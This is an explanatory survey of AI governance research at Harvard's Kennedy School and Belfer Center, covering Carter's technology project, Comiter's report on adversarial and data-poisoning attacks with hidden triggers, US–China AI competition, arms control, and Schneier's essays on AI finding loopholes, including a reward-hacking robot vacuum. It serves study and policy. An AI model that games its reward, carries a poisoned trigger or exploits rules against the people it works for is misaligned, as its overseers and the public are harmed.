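# AI governance work at Harvard Kennedy School and the Belfer Center, 2019–2025

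## Ash Carter and the Technology and Public Purpose project

Harvard Kennedy School is Harvard University's school of public policy. Much of its work on security, diplomacy, energy and technology takes place at its Belfer Center for Science and International Affairs, a research centre founded in 1973. Ash Carter, a former US defense secretary, directed the Belfer Center from 2017 until his death in October 2022. The school's Ash Center for Democratic Governance and Innovation is named after a donor, not Carter.

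Both centres rely on fellows, who are researchers, officials or people from industry. They join for a limited time, in residence or remotely, and publish under their own names. The Belfer Center had close to 250 fellows in 2022, from master's students to senior professionals. A paper with the centre's name on it is therefore not a statement by Harvard. Papers usually carry a disclaimer that the views are the authors' alone, and authors sometimes contradict each other or the director.

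Carter earned degrees in physics and medieval history at Yale and a doctorate in theoretical physics at Oxford. He joined the Belfer Center in 1984 and moved back and forth between Harvard and the Pentagon, where he rose to defense secretary under President Obama (2015–2017). Harvard Magazine's *Ashton Carter Returns to Kennedy School* (2017) reported his return to Harvard to succeed Graham Allison, who had directed the center since 1994.

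A year later Carter founded the Technology and Public Purpose project, or TAPP, to steer new technologies toward the public good. He explained his reasons in a Harvard Gazette interview, *Bending technology toward the light* (2020). He argued that technologists have a moral duty to think about the results of their work, and also a selfish reason to do so, since the public will turn against technology whose net effect is bad. He wanted technologists' self-regulation to supplement government regulation, not replace it. He described AI as "essentially machine-assisted human decision-making". Much of his later argument depends on that description, because if the machine only assists, a person has still made the decision and can answer for it.

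Carter built and led TAPP, but the Belfer Center had another early AI effort in a different programme. In April 2018, as Agrawal reported in The Harvard Crimson, the centre set up a Council on the Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence, with Bank of America paying for the first three years. The security technologist Bruce Schneier later helped to organise the council's weekly seminars.

### Fellows, working groups and prizes

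The project had a small staff and relied on its affiliates for its reach. Laura Manley directed it until August 2021, and Amritha Jayanti, the associate director, stayed until it ended. The staff also included a project manager and a few research assistants.

A resident fellowship began in 2020–21 with seven practitioners from government, business and civil society, who each spent an academic year on one project. Few of the projects concerned AI. The papers in the Belfer Center's *Technology and Public Purpose Fellowship Recap* cover social media companies' rules on nudity, technical hiring in the federal government, tax credits for research, and a set of indicators for venture capitalists who want to avoid harmful investments. The fellowship had six fellows in its second year and four in its third.

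The non-resident fellows, who kept their jobs elsewhere, brought more knowledge of AI. Those the Belfer Center listed in 2021 included DJ Patil, the first US chief data scientist; Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, a board member of the Partnership on AI, an industry and civil-society body; and Karen Hao, then senior AI editor at MIT Technology Review. Hao had spent nine months investigating Facebook's responsible-AI work. According to the Belfer Center's *Harvard Kennedy School’s Technology and Public Purpose Project Welcomes New Non-Resident Fellows*, her findings were cited at a congressional hearing on misinformation two weeks after they appeared in March 2021.

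TAPP also ran the Boston Tech Hub Faculty Working Group, which brought professors from Harvard and neighbouring universities together with senior decision-makers from the area. It met eight times a year in 2021 and 2022. The members discussed recommendation algorithms, mRNA drugs, offshore energy and reform of Section 230, the US law that shields online platforms from liability for what users post.

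The Tech Spotlight, an annual prize for technologists, drew more than 200 nominees from 18 countries in its first round. In October 2020, one of the three top awards went to Google's AI Model Cards, short documents that describe what a machine-learning model can do and where it fails. The Belfer Center reported that Google researcher Meg Mitchell explained the need for the cards by citing face recognition systems that misidentify Black women more often than other people in criminal searches. Carter called the cards an attempt to help technologists regulate themselves, and added that Google had made mistakes.

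### What legislators got to read

TAPP's factsheets were the part of its work aimed most directly at lawmakers. The Belfer Center wrote that members of Congress and other policymakers had asked for help, and the project responded with short papers on individual technologies. Each paper explained the technical basics at a conversational level, then covered the policy problems and listed questions for officials to ask.

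In the factsheet *Artificial Intelligence*, Santus, Christin and Jayaram (2020) define AI as machines performing tasks that typically require human intelligence. They explain machine learning, neural networks and the difference between learning from labelled examples and learning by reward. They doubt that one agency could regulate so broad a field. They expect the right rules to depend on the application, since transport regulators already had authority over self-driving cars and health regulators over diagnostic software. Where no special law existed, courts had been applying ordinary product liability.

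Santus and colleagues then discuss eight areas of concern, including bias, privacy, labour, fake images and text, and the risk that a few companies monopolise data and computing power. In a short passage on the long term, they describe the "alignment problem", the question of how to make AI systems share human values and goals. They also ask whether anyone should build a machine that surpasses human intelligence, given the risks.

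The appendix is the most practical part. It lists questions an official could ask about a particular AI product, starting with which decisions it automates and whether a person can override them. If so, the official could ask what information would tell that person when to step in, and whether training for the job is compulsory. Other questions are how the developer sourced the data, whether anyone has checked for discrimination against legally protected groups and other groups that are harder to recognise, whether the system could foreseeably take a human life, and what happens to jobs in the industry.

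These are good questions for a product with a known task, such as a résumé screener or a car. Santus and colleagues described the AI applications of their day as "narrow", meaning built to do one thing. The factsheet soon became outdated on this point. An official who put the first question to the maker of a general-purpose chatbot would get no useful answer, because the users decide what it does.

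The Belfer Center lists 167 publications for the *Technology and Public Purpose* project. In one of them, Devin Gladden, a fellow in the first resident group, argued that drivers should know when they are sharing the road with a self-driving test vehicle. Gladden expected tests and pilot schemes to multiply over the following two years, so that more drivers would meet such cars. The proposal fills a gap in the factsheet, which covers only whether a product's users know that they are dealing with AI and so leaves out other drivers, who are not users and never agreed to take part in a test.

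The other is *Artificial Intelligence & Machine Learning* (Eddine Abail, Nadadur and colleagues, 2023), a new primer from April 2023 that staff members wrote with outside authors from Bloomberg and a consulting firm. They argue for action partly by comparing the United States with Europe and Asia, which were taking the lead in writing rules for AI, and they saw a pressing need for American legislators to "remain engaged". The 2020 factsheet contains the same plea in almost the same words, so the project evidently still thought it necessary after three years of briefing Congress.

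### Carter's engineering approach to AI ethics

Carter set out his own views most fully in *The Moral Dimension of AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), an essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. It begins with a scene he had imagined as a Pentagon official, in which he stands before the cameras after an airstrike has killed bystanders and says that it is tragic, but the machine did it. The public would rightly call that answer immoral. Carter looks for a better one in engineering rather than law, in what designers can do beforehand so that someone can later explain and defend what happened.

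The scene motivated Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's 2012 policy on autonomous weapons, which Carter established as deputy secretary. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a "man in the loop", a phrase Carter considers technically ignorant. Such weapons are meant to act faster than people can, often with no communication link, and guided missiles have long steered themselves through the last seconds of flight. He therefore argues that human judgment has to enter in other ways.

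In TAPP's own earlier factsheet for legislators, Santus and colleagues described the directive differently, giving "robust human-in-the-loop systems" as an example of what it stressed. A congressional aide who relied on them might have expected a person to approve each shot. Carter's reading fits the words he quotes better, but it leaves more open than his public position as secretary, which was that the Pentagon would not use truly autonomous systems to apply lethal force. The sentence he quotes bans nothing and leaves designers and commanders to interpret "appropriate levels".

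The essay then takes an AI system apart into algorithm, data and application.

Carter gave up on literal transparency for algorithms, because a model's output comes from an enormous number of tiny calculations that usually nobody can retrace. He had been more hopeful at a TAPP event in January 2019, where, according to the Belfer Center's *Responsible AI*, he wanted transparency to be a design criterion so that people could explain AI in human and ethical terms. By 2022 he was proposing substitutes. One was to make ethics a design goal from the start, with federal funding for the research, since he expected companies to underinvest "until some terrible wrong occurs". He thought government could also apply pressure as a customer, because in his experience engineers who say something can't be done tend to manage it once the buyer makes it a condition of purchase.

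Carter's other substitute is to control the process by which people build the algorithm. His model is the handling of nuclear weapons. Bombs are designed with coded locks, but anyone who moves or repairs one must also work beside a second person qualified in the same specialty, and even the secretary of defense could not be alone with a warhead. His counterexample is the Boeing 737 Max, which crashed twice after regulators reportedly failed to check changes to the flight controls and after the company dropped a rule that the software must take readings from two sensors. He wants qualified review to become the industry standard for AI. Because companies will not show their algorithms to competitors, he argues that government should help certify the results, as it already does in other industries where it handles trade secrets. He adds that AI can help by running huge numbers of inputs through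 a system and searching the outputs for oddities.

Carter argues that a data audit should start with where the data came from. He warns that a promise of anonymity is nearly worthless, especially once someone combines two databases. He prefers techniques such as differential privacy, which the US Census Bureau uses and which mixes a measured amount of false data into the true data. He also says companies should not hide behind informed consent, because few people can foresee what they are consenting to. The auditors then examine the training data, the data the system will encounter in use, and how well the two match. They check whether minorities are present in reasonable numbers, whether the data set is out of date, and who attached the original labels.

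How much of this effort a system needs depends on its use. Errors are tolerable in advertising, and in commerce and parts of finance people can mostly factor the cost of errors into prices. Systems used in weapons, policing, medicine, vehicles, credit, housing, employment and parts of political life need all of it.

Carter concludes that neither the newness nor the complexity of AI can excuse an immoral outcome. Yet he also writes that occasional tragic outcomes are defensible if the builders have used these techniques with care. The two statements are consistent only if builders are blamed for negligence and not for the harm itself. That is a familiar and reasonable legal idea, but it lets complexity excuse some outcomes, because the accidents that remain after a careful process are the ones nobody could foresee in such a complex system. Carter describes sufficient care only as "good enough"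 for the purpose, and names no error rate or test that would settle the question for a weapon or a medical device.

Later systems exposed the other weakness. Boeing's engineers could require two sensors because they knew which sensor fed which control. A large neural network has no labelled part that corresponds to sparing civilians, for example, so even a fully qualified reviewer may have nothing definite to review. Testing inputs and outputs avoids this problem, as Carter hoped, but only for the inputs that a person or a checking AI tries. His data audit also depends on knowing where the system will operate. He published the essay in the spring of 2022, some months before ChatGPT made a general-purpose language model available to the public, and a model that writes code in one window and gives medical advice in the next has no single set of conditions to match against the training data.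 His division of applications by risk still works better than his other proposals, because a hospital or an army that adopts such a model can test it for its own use. This shifts much of the responsibility from the developer to the buyer, which Carter does not discuss.

Carter thought rivals such as China would probably not share American scruples, but he was confident that the United States would lose nothing strategically by having them, because good engineering could deliver both performance and ethics. The essay offers no evidence for this beyond his own experience, though that was considerable.

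### The Democracy and Internet Governance Initiative

The largest TAPP project of Carter's last years concerned social media more than AI. In August 2021, he and Nancy Gibbs, a former editor-in-chief of TIME who directs the Kennedy School's Shorenstein Center on media and politics, launched the Democracy and Internet Governance Initiative. Its researchers consulted over 100 experts and interested parties through interviews, working groups and written reviews, collected more than 200 proposals for governing platforms in the United States, and compared how other industries had come to be regulated. The initiative published its results in *Towards Digital Platforms and Public Purpose* in July 2023, nine months after Carter's death.

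The researchers found that Congress had considered at least 58 proposals, and that companies had tried, in some form, all but six of the 70 proposals in an initial set. The second figure is less informative than it seems, because the researchers had only public information and could seldom tell whether a trial had helped. This lack of evidence became their central complaint. Platforms hold the data on how their products affect people and treat it as proprietary, so outside researchers rely on what users report about themselves.

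The report first proposes changing how Americans argue about the problem. It sorts harms into seven kinds (health and safety, finances, privacy, reputation, working life, sovereignty and public goods), each covering harms to individuals and to communities. The report treats misinformation as a cause of harm rather than a kind of harm, as when a false claim about a herb that induces abortion leads someone to injure themselves. This choice is partly tactical, because a debate about misinformation immediately becomes a debate about free speech, while the two parties are more likely to agree on children's health.

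Under the practical recommendations, companies would first disclose what they know about risks to users. Experts would then develop shared measurements, much as marketing firms already measure engagement in detail. Industry and civil society would turn those measurements into voluntary standards, and Congress would eventually write the standards into law and empower an agency to enforce them. The model is American drug regulation, where expert-led standards came before the Pure Food and Drug Act. Courts would also recognise psychological and reputational harm, not only physical threats. Generative AI is presented as worsening the problem, because it makes convincing fakes easy to produce and can evade moderation software, but also as an opening for change, because it had unsettled the big companies' positions.

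The Democracy and Internet Governance Initiative urged people not to wait for government and hoped that market pressure would lead companies to disclose. Its own account gives little ground for that hope, since it said these companies had "chosen to largely opt out" of voluntary disclosure and standards for consumer risks. If the whole sequence starts with disclosure, and companies gain by refusing it, a legal mandate probably has to come first. Another 2023 TAPP paper, *The Blueprint for a New Government Agency*, went further in that direction and proposed a federal watchdog for digital services.

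The Shorenstein Center took over the initiative for a second phase of research in 2023 and 2024, with case studies and meetings on reducing online harms. This continued the school's work on the subject, a more modest result than a company or legislature adopting the framework.

### The end of the project

TAPP ended less than a year after its founder, Ash Carter, died. In November 2022 Venkatesh Narayanamurti and Eric Rosenbach, the Belfer Center's co-director, took over as faculty directors, and the center announced plans for 2023 that included research on platforms and on the CHIPS and Science Act, the new law subsidising American semiconductor manufacturing. A last group of fellows presented their work in spring 2023. The programme in the Belfer Center's *Technology and Public Purpose Summit 2023* (2023) lists sessions on solar power, blockchain organisations, semiconductors, brain disease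 and internet governance, but none devoted to AI, although ChatGPT had already drawn wide public attention to it. Jayanti (2023), in *Summit Envisions a Future of Public Purpose-Driven Innovation*, thanked Carter for building the community and promised to "carry the torch forward".

By summer the project had stopped. The Belfer Center (2024) wrote in its annual report for 2023 that TAPP "is no longer active" and gave no reason. The project's web page now describes its work in the past tense. Rosenbach had meanwhile started the Defense, Emerging Technology, and Strategy program, which moved Belfer's technology work closer to the military. In September 2024 the centre opened a broader programme on emerging technology and global policy. The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Kennedy School Belfer Center Launches New Program* presented it as the first major step by the Kennedy School's new dean, Jeremy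 Weinstein, to expand the school's teaching and research on technology.

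## Belfer Center research on AI and national security

Greg Allen and Taniel Chan argued in a 2017 Belfer study, *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, that AI could transform national security as much as nuclear weapons, aircraft, computers and biotechnology had. Researchers at the centre then studied the narrower questions of whether an enemy can make AI systems fail, who is ahead in building them, and whether rivals could agree to limit them.

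### Can AI systems be attacked?

*Attacking Artificial Intelligence* (Comiter, 2019) argued that AI systems can be attacked and that nobody knew how to fix the problem. Marcus Comiter was then a doctoral student in computer science at Harvard and a non-resident Belfer fellow. He defined an "AI attack" as deliberately manipulating an AI system so that it malfunctions. The attacker may want to cause damage, hide something, or set off so many false alarms that the operators switch the system off.

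In an input attack, the attacker changes the input the system receives. Comiter's main example is a stop sign with a few pieces of tape on it. A human driver would ignore the tape, but a self-driving car might classify the sign as a green light. In the 2018 experiment he cites, the software classified it as a speed limit sign. An attacker can also alter the pixels of a digital image too slightly for anyone to notice. These attacks don't require breaking into a computer, and the target may be working as its designers intended.

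A poisoning attack happens earlier, while developers are building the system. The attacker may slip mislabelled examples into the training data, behave unusually while someone is collecting that data, or replace the finished model with a corrupted copy. The resulting model may work normally until it encounters a trigger the attacker chose.

Comiter argued that these weaknesses come from the way machine learning works, so a programmer can't fix them by correcting faulty lines of code, as with an ordinary software bug. A model learns which patterns of pixels go with the label "stop sign", but not what a sign is. The patterns hold for the kinds of variation in its training data, such as sun, shade and different angles. An attacker looks for a variation missing from that data and will always find one, because a finite dataset can't cover every possible alteration. A model's calculations are also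 hard to retrace, a problem Carter faced too, which makes it hard to tell an attack from an ordinary error. Comiter expected these weaknesses to last for the foreseeable future, though not necessarily forever, and wanted the government to fund research on more robust models.

Comiter names five exposed areas: content filters on social networks, the military, law enforcement, human tasks that companies are handing over to AI, and civil society. The military faces special difficulties, partly because an enemy may capture a drone and study the model on board. Military data is also expensive to collect, so different branches share it, and one stolen or poisoned dataset then endangers every system trained on it. Even perfect secrecy may not help, because if the Pentagon trains software to recognise an enemy's aircraft by their radar signatures, the enemy can collect the same signatures from its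 own aircraft and practise on those. In civil society, the attackers may be the people who need protection. Comiter compares citizens who fool a repressive government's surveillance software to those who use Tor or a VPN to avoid being watched online.

Since he expected no cure, Comiter proposed to manage the risk through "AI Security Compliance", which he modelled on the payment-card industry's rules for companies that handle card transactions. Before adopting an AI system, an organisation would ask what the system is worth, how easily someone could attack it, how much damage would follow, what it would cost to do without it, and whether there are alternatives. The answer might be to use AI only under human supervision. A filter for extremist content passes his test despite being easy to fool, because people cannot check everything that users upload and a failed filter is no worse than none.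 (That last point holds only if the company hasn't dismissed its human moderators in the meantime.)

Organisations would also have to guard their data and models as carefully as passwords, watch for users who keep probing a system with similar inputs, and write plans for responding to attacks. They would map which systems share data, so that they know at once what else a breach affects. Comiter wanted the rules to be mandatory for government uses, for companies selling AI to the government, and for private uses where an attack could do severe harm, but optional for other companies.

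The most serious drawback Comiter concedes is a conflict with fairness. Outsiders check AI systems for bias by examining published data and models, which attackers also want. He suggests giving access to a trusted auditor instead. He also admits that one scheme would have to suit both start-ups and large companies, that the technology was changing quickly, and that companies would call the rules a burden or deny that their uses were high-risk. The payment-card rules on which he models his proposal mostly require controls that stop known kinds of theft, while his rules would make attacks harder and less damaging but leave the underlying weakness in place. A certificate of compliance could therefore give buyers too much confidence.

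Christo Wilson, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, called the problems described in Comiter's Belfer Center report "very real" in Boston Global Forum's *Professor Christo Wilson comments on the report by Belfer Center* (2019). His "only quibble" was the term "AI attack". Security researchers call the subject adversarial learning, so an official who searched for Comiter's phrase would miss the technical literature. The researchers' vocabulary was still in use in 2025, when Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues titled the US standards institute's catalogue of attacks and defences *Adversarial Machine Learning*. Alina Oprea is the specialist Wilson had recommended in 2019.

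Congress passed something close to Comiter's plan in December 2025, as part of the annual defence act. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) gives the text, which requires the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI it buys and to make contractors follow it. The framework must cover data poisoning, tampering and theft, with the strictest rules for the most capable systems. The Pentagon must also weigh the framework's benefits against the drawbacks of slowing AI down. A neighbouring section on the Pentagon's own use of AI also covers jailbreaks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. Jailbreaks are prompts that get a language model to ignore its rules, so they count as input attacks in Comiter's sense. Section 1513 does not mention Comiter, and Congress may well have got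 the idea elsewhere.

Carrying it out has been harder. The law requires the Pentagon to build on its existing cybersecurity certification for contractors, but in July 2026 the Pentagon suspended the second phase of that scheme. SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) reported that government research had suggested the scheme would drive many companies out of defence work. Comiter had correctly predicted the complaint about burdens. Contractors still assess themselves, but Wakeman (2026) noted in *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day ‘reform’ review* that the planned certification by outsiders would not go ahead. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that a task force had outlined reforms by October. The Washington Examiner's opinion piece *Binders won’t stop bullets*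 pointed out that the deadline for the first progress report on the AI framework passed in mid-June.

The European Union has also delayed its duties for high-risk AI systems. Article 15 of its AI Act requires cybersecurity for these systems, and Digital Policy Alert records that an amending law came into force on 27 July 2026 with a grace period. Forkast gives the new dates for high-risk duties as December 2027 for listed uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

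### Who is ahead, the United States or China?

Graham Allison, who directed the Belfer Center before Carter, wrote *The Great Tech Rivalry* (2021) with Kevin Klyman, Karina Barbesino and Hugo Yen. They judged that China had already caught up in AI, adopting the view of Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, that China was a "full-spectrum peer competitor".

Their evidence came mostly from consumer markets, investment and research output. The Chinese speech-recognition company iFlytek had 700 million users, almost twice as many as Apple's Siri. WeChat Pay had 900 million users in China, compared with 44 million for Apple Pay in the United States. China had overtaken the United States in total citations of AI papers in 2020 and had six times as many patent publications in deep learning. Chinese teenagers had won 88 gold medals at the international programming olympiad, compared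 with 55 for American teenagers.

Some of these figures have little to do with the ability to build advanced AI. WeChat Pay's success, for example, owes more to how people in China pay for things. The expert testimony is also less independent than it looks. Schmidt was an outside reviewer of the report and had chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Allison and colleagues quote as further support. The commission had warned that China could surpass the United States within a decade, which implies it hadn't yet done so.

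The report's conclusion is more qualified than its headline. Allison and colleagues expected China to have the advantage if progress over the next decade depended on applying existing methods, and the United States if it depended on breakthroughs in algorithms and hardware. They noted that American companies employed half of the world's best AI researchers and that American papers won far more prizes at the main conferences. ChatGPT appeared eleven months later, and competition shifted to large language models, which depended on new algorithms and advanced chips. This was much closer to the scenario that favoured the United States.

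By June 2025 another Belfer team put the United States clearly ahead. *Critical and Emerging Technologies Index* (Rosenbach, Baltussen et al., 2025) scored 25 countries, and Europe as a bloc, on five technologies. In AI, the team found China and Europe "roughly tied in the second tier". Eric Rosenbach, Carter's former chief of staff at the Pentagon, directs the program that produced the index, Defense, Emerging Technology, and Strategy (DETS).

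This is a composite index, which means that the authors put each measurement on a common scale, multiply it by a weight and add up the results. Their AI score has eight parts:

| What the index measures | Share of the AI score | Share of the whole index |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | 20% | 5% |
| Publications | 20% | 5% |
| Notable models | 15% | 3.75% |
| Ranked supercomputers | 15% | 3.75% |
| Internet users and broadband | 15% | 3.75% |
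| Accuracy of top models | 10% | 2.5% |
| International role | 2.5% | 0.625% |
| Laws | 2.5% | 0.625% |

AI makes up 25% of the index, behind semiconductors at 35%. The supercomputer count is 15% of the AI score, so it accounts for 3.75% of a country's total, or at most 3.75 points out of 100.

The ranking depends on these choices. The United States leads in funding, notable models, supercomputers and accuracy, which together make up 60% of the AI score. China leads in publications and in internet users and broadband, which make up 35%. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the United States is 30 points ahead on each of its four measures and China is 40 points ahead on each of its two. Ignoring the remaining 5%, the United States leads by 0.60 × 30 − 0.35 × 40 = 4 points. Someone who thinks people and data matter most might swap the two weights, and China would then lead by 0.60 × 40 − 0.35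 × 30 = 13.5 points.

The tie for second place between China and Europe looks especially fragile. Rosenbach and colleagues put China ahead of Europe in funding, publications and data, and about level with it in supercomputers and notable models. Europe can only have caught up on laws, international role and test accuracy, which make up the remaining 15% of the weighting, so a reader who cares little about those measures would rank China second. Rosenbach and colleagues call their weights for the five technologies provisional and encourage users to change them in the online version.

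They also doubt some of their proxies. Their measure of skilled people counts high-impact publications without adjusting for population, which favours large countries. Cloud computing is also hard to measure. The United Arab Emirates scores poorly on venture capital for AI, yet controls a great deal of computing power through the company G42. Supercomputer rankings are an imperfect substitute because they omit many private AI data centres.

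Both Belfer reports give China the lead in data and research volume, so they disagree less about the facts than their headlines suggest. Allison and colleagues built much of their case on those strengths, while Rosenbach and colleagues gave them about a third of the weight and added direct measures of models and computing. The later approach is better for judging which country can build the most capable systems, though it may understate how widely a country uses them. Rosenbach's team also warned that two Chinese models from 2025, DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3, had shown that the American lead was more vulnerable than people had assumed.

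That lead still existed in late 2026, but it was short. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, ranked models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as the top three in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (November 2026). The best models that anyone can download and run were Chinese, and they were some months behind the American leaders.

### Can rivals agree on limits?

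Allison wrote about the rivalry again in October 2023, this time with former secretary of state Henry Kissinger. *The Path to AI Arms Control* (Kissinger and Allison, 2023) drew on the Cold War for evidence that bitter enemies can restrain a dangerous technology.

The first attempt at nuclear arms control failed when the Soviet Union rejected a 1946 US proposal to transfer American atomic weapons to a UN authority. Later agreements were narrower and rested on fears that both sides shared. The two countries banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere because of fallout, limited missile defences so that neither would feel pressed to strike first, and promoted the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty because neither wanted more countries to have the bomb. Kissinger and Allison therefore expected proposals to pause AI, abolish it or put it under a world authority to fail, as the 1946 plan had. They argued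 that no great power had ever given up a technology that a rival might use to threaten its survival. They had more hope for agreements on particular dangers, and saw a brief opportunity while only the United States and China could train the most advanced models.

They also name three ways in which AI differs from nuclear weapons. Governments built the bomb, but private companies are building AI, and they will give too little weight to national interests. AI is digital, so its use is harder to observe than physical warheads, which can be counted. Nuclear arms control took decades, and AI is moving too fast for that, so limits would have to come before countries build AI into their defences.

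Kissinger and Allison wanted President Biden and President Xi to meet privately, perhaps around the Asia-Pacific summit in San Francisco that November, and discuss how each was preventing catastrophic uses of AI. American and Chinese scientists would then advise on the next round of talks. In the United States, a bipartisan commission would propose mandatory safeguards, including continuous assessment of the computing power needed to train large models and tests for extreme risks before release. Formal negotiations would eventually lead to an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Researchers at the Kennedy School later examined which AI safety topics rivals could study together.

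Their second difference is a serious problem for the last proposal. Nuclear inspectors can measure uranium, and Kissinger and Allison write that limits emerged where each side could verify what the other was doing. They do not explain what an AI inspector would look for. Computing power is the most likely candidate, because training a leading model takes huge data centres, but a finished model is a file that someone can copy. Even physical nuclear tests were hard to police. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) opens its warnings for AI with the test-ban talks of early 1963, when the two sides differed only on how many inspections to allow. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that summer left underground tests legal.

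Others reject the goal of AI arms control itself. Dodge and Hochberg, in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026), stress how much AI could add to a state's power. Kissinger and Allison expected the desire for that power to defeat a pause, and it could also defeat a narrower agreement if either side thought the other was cheating.

Biden and Xi met in California in November 2023 and agreed to hold talks on AI, which officials began in Geneva in May 2024. In November 2024, the two leaders affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was the kind of limited promise the Cold War precedent would suggest, but it included no means of verification. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, saw little sign in June 2026 of an AI arms control agreement between the two countries.

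Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) start with the companies instead in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*. Stephen Herzog is an associate of the Belfer Center's Project on Managing the Atom, and all three work with the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies in California. They accept that AI "fits poorly" with treaties on things that states can define, limit and monitor, partly because military and civilian uses are hard to separate. Diplomacy was also going badly. The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals had expired in February 2026, and negotiators at that year's review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had deleted every reference to AI from the draft text.

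They use "anticipatory" arms control to mean restraint before a technology becomes a weapon or spreads too far to restrict. They worry less about a terrorist building a bomb in a cave than about AI helping technically advanced states overcome the remaining obstacles to a weapon, or persuading leaders that they have a brief chance to strike. In April 2026 the James Martin Center brought more than 100 experts from governments, universities, weapons laboratories and AI companies to Pacific Grove, near the site of a 1975 meeting on the risks of genetic engineering. The organisers afterwards published seven principles, including meaningful human control over nuclear weapons and a duty on AI developers to help anticipate risks.

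Companies can act on such principles without waiting for a treaty, for instance by restricting the release of a model that could help design a pathogen. But the principles are voluntary, and companies face no penalty for ignoring them. Shaw and colleagues admit that many AI firms and investors do not yet see nuclear and biological restraint as their responsibility, and that the process must reach people who are not already convinced. They plan a second conference for April 2027, in partnership with the UN's disarmament research institute.

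## Bruce Schneier on AI and democracy

Bruce Schneier, known for his work in cryptography and computer security, lectures at the Kennedy School and is a fellow of its Ash Center. Unlike Comiter, who studied how people can attack AI systems, Schneier asked what would happen once AI systems could attack the rules people live by. He first addressed this question at length in *The Coming AI Hackers* (2021), an essay for the Belfer Center.

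### Loopholes at computer speed

Schneier uses "hack" for a clever use of a system that its rules allow but their makers did not intend, and that puts someone else at a disadvantage. Gamblers who count cards are hacking blackjack, not cheating, and Formula One teams hack the rulebook when they change a car in a way nobody had thought to forbid.

His main example is the tax code, which works a little like a computer program that takes in a year's financial information and calculates the amount owed. A typo in the 2017 US tax law classed military death benefits as earned income, and bereaved families got surprise bills of $10,000 or more. Schneier calls this a bug but not a vulnerability, since nobody could use it to pay less. The "Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich" was a vulnerability that technology companies exploited by assigning their intellectual property to foreign subsidiaries, then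 using gaps between American, Irish and Dutch law to move the profits to tax havens.

To find such a scheme, an AI needs the rules in a form it can process, a goal, and some way to measure progress. In an invented example, a company earns $100 million in a country with a 20% profits tax, so it owes $20 million. The AI tries different arrangements and calculates the tax under each. In one, a subsidiary in a country with a 2% tax owns the company's patents and charges $90 million a year for their use. The company then owes $2 million on its remaining $10 million, the subsidiary owes $1.8 million, and the total falls to $3.8 million. An accountant could think of this too, but an AI could check millions of combinations of subsidiaries, countries and contracts, including some too complicated for any accountant to consider.

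An AI might also find a loophole that nobody asked it to look for. One programmer wanted a robot vacuum to stop bumping into furniture, so he rewarded it for not triggering its bumper sensors. It learned to drive backwards, because it had no sensors at the back. Schneier thinks accidental hacks are more dangerous than deliberate ones, because the AI's owners may never notice them.

In 2021 Schneier expected AI to change the speed, scale and scope of hacking, and by 2023 he had added sophistication. Speed increases because an AI could complete in seconds a search that takes experts months. Scale grows because software can repeat a trick endlessly. For example, the online service DoNotPay automated appeals against parking tickets and helped overturn hundreds of thousands of them. Scope grows as institutions hand more kinds of decisions to AI, such as those on loans and bail, which gives hackers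 more to exploit. Sophistication concerns how many factors an AI can weigh at once. His co-author Nathan Sanders told Big Think that people can hold five, maybe seven, ideas in their heads.

Governments repair laws much more slowly than this. Almost four years after the 2017 tax law, Congress still had not corrected the typo about military families, although everyone agreed it was a mistake. Schneier expected the rich to benefit most from new loopholes, because they can pay for the search. He also thought defenders would eventually win, after a dangerous period in which attackers searched old software and old laws for flaws. A legislator or journalist could run a bill through the same kind of AI before the vote and publish the loopholes. This hope is better founded for software than for law, because software companies generally want to fix their flaws, while lobbyists, as Schneier points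 out, put some tax loopholes there on purpose.

Schneier correctly predicted that AI would become good at hacking software. At a hacking contest in 2016, the one AI system that played against human teams came last, and he guessed that AI would routinely win within a decade. Adkins, Evron and Schneier (2025) noted in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* that by June 2025 the AI company XBOW led the US rankings on HackerOne, a site where outsiders report security flaws to companies. In 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos could find software flaws and turn them into working attacks by itself. Digital Today reported that Mozilla used it to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser. The Berkman Klein Center (2026), Harvard's centre for research on the internet, publicised a forecast by Schneier and Barath Raghavan of "a few years of constant hacks" while software companies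 catch up.

There is less evidence about laws, but it supports the same conclusion. *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) tested language models on checking American tax-minimisation strategies, completing partial ones and inventing new ones. One model produced a strategy that appeared to be novel. A June 2026 Science news story excerpted by a forum user, *AI models have a troubling knack for discovering legal loopholes*, described a model that found loopholes around patent expiry and the reforms that would close them. Some of the loopholes were new, and the researchers kept those secret.

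Schneier wrote in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* (2026) that he expected models like Mythos to find tax loopholes as well as they find software flaws. One reason for doubt is that an AI gets far less feedback on tax schemes. A programmer can run an attack on software and see at once whether it works, while a tax scheme works only if it survives the tax authority and the courts. However, Schneier overestimated a different obstacle in 2021. He thought someone would first have to translate all the rules into a formal language, which is hard to do with ambiguous laws, but language models can read the statutes as written.

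Schneier said finance was probably the first place to look for AI-generated hacks, because its rules are easy to put into a computer. His evidence was high-frequency trading, in which computers carry out human strategies very fast, which is different from discovering new ones. In a later post on his website, Schneier on Security, he still wrote only that someone "might" set an AI to search financial regulations for profitable loopholes.

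### Polling a chatbot instead of people

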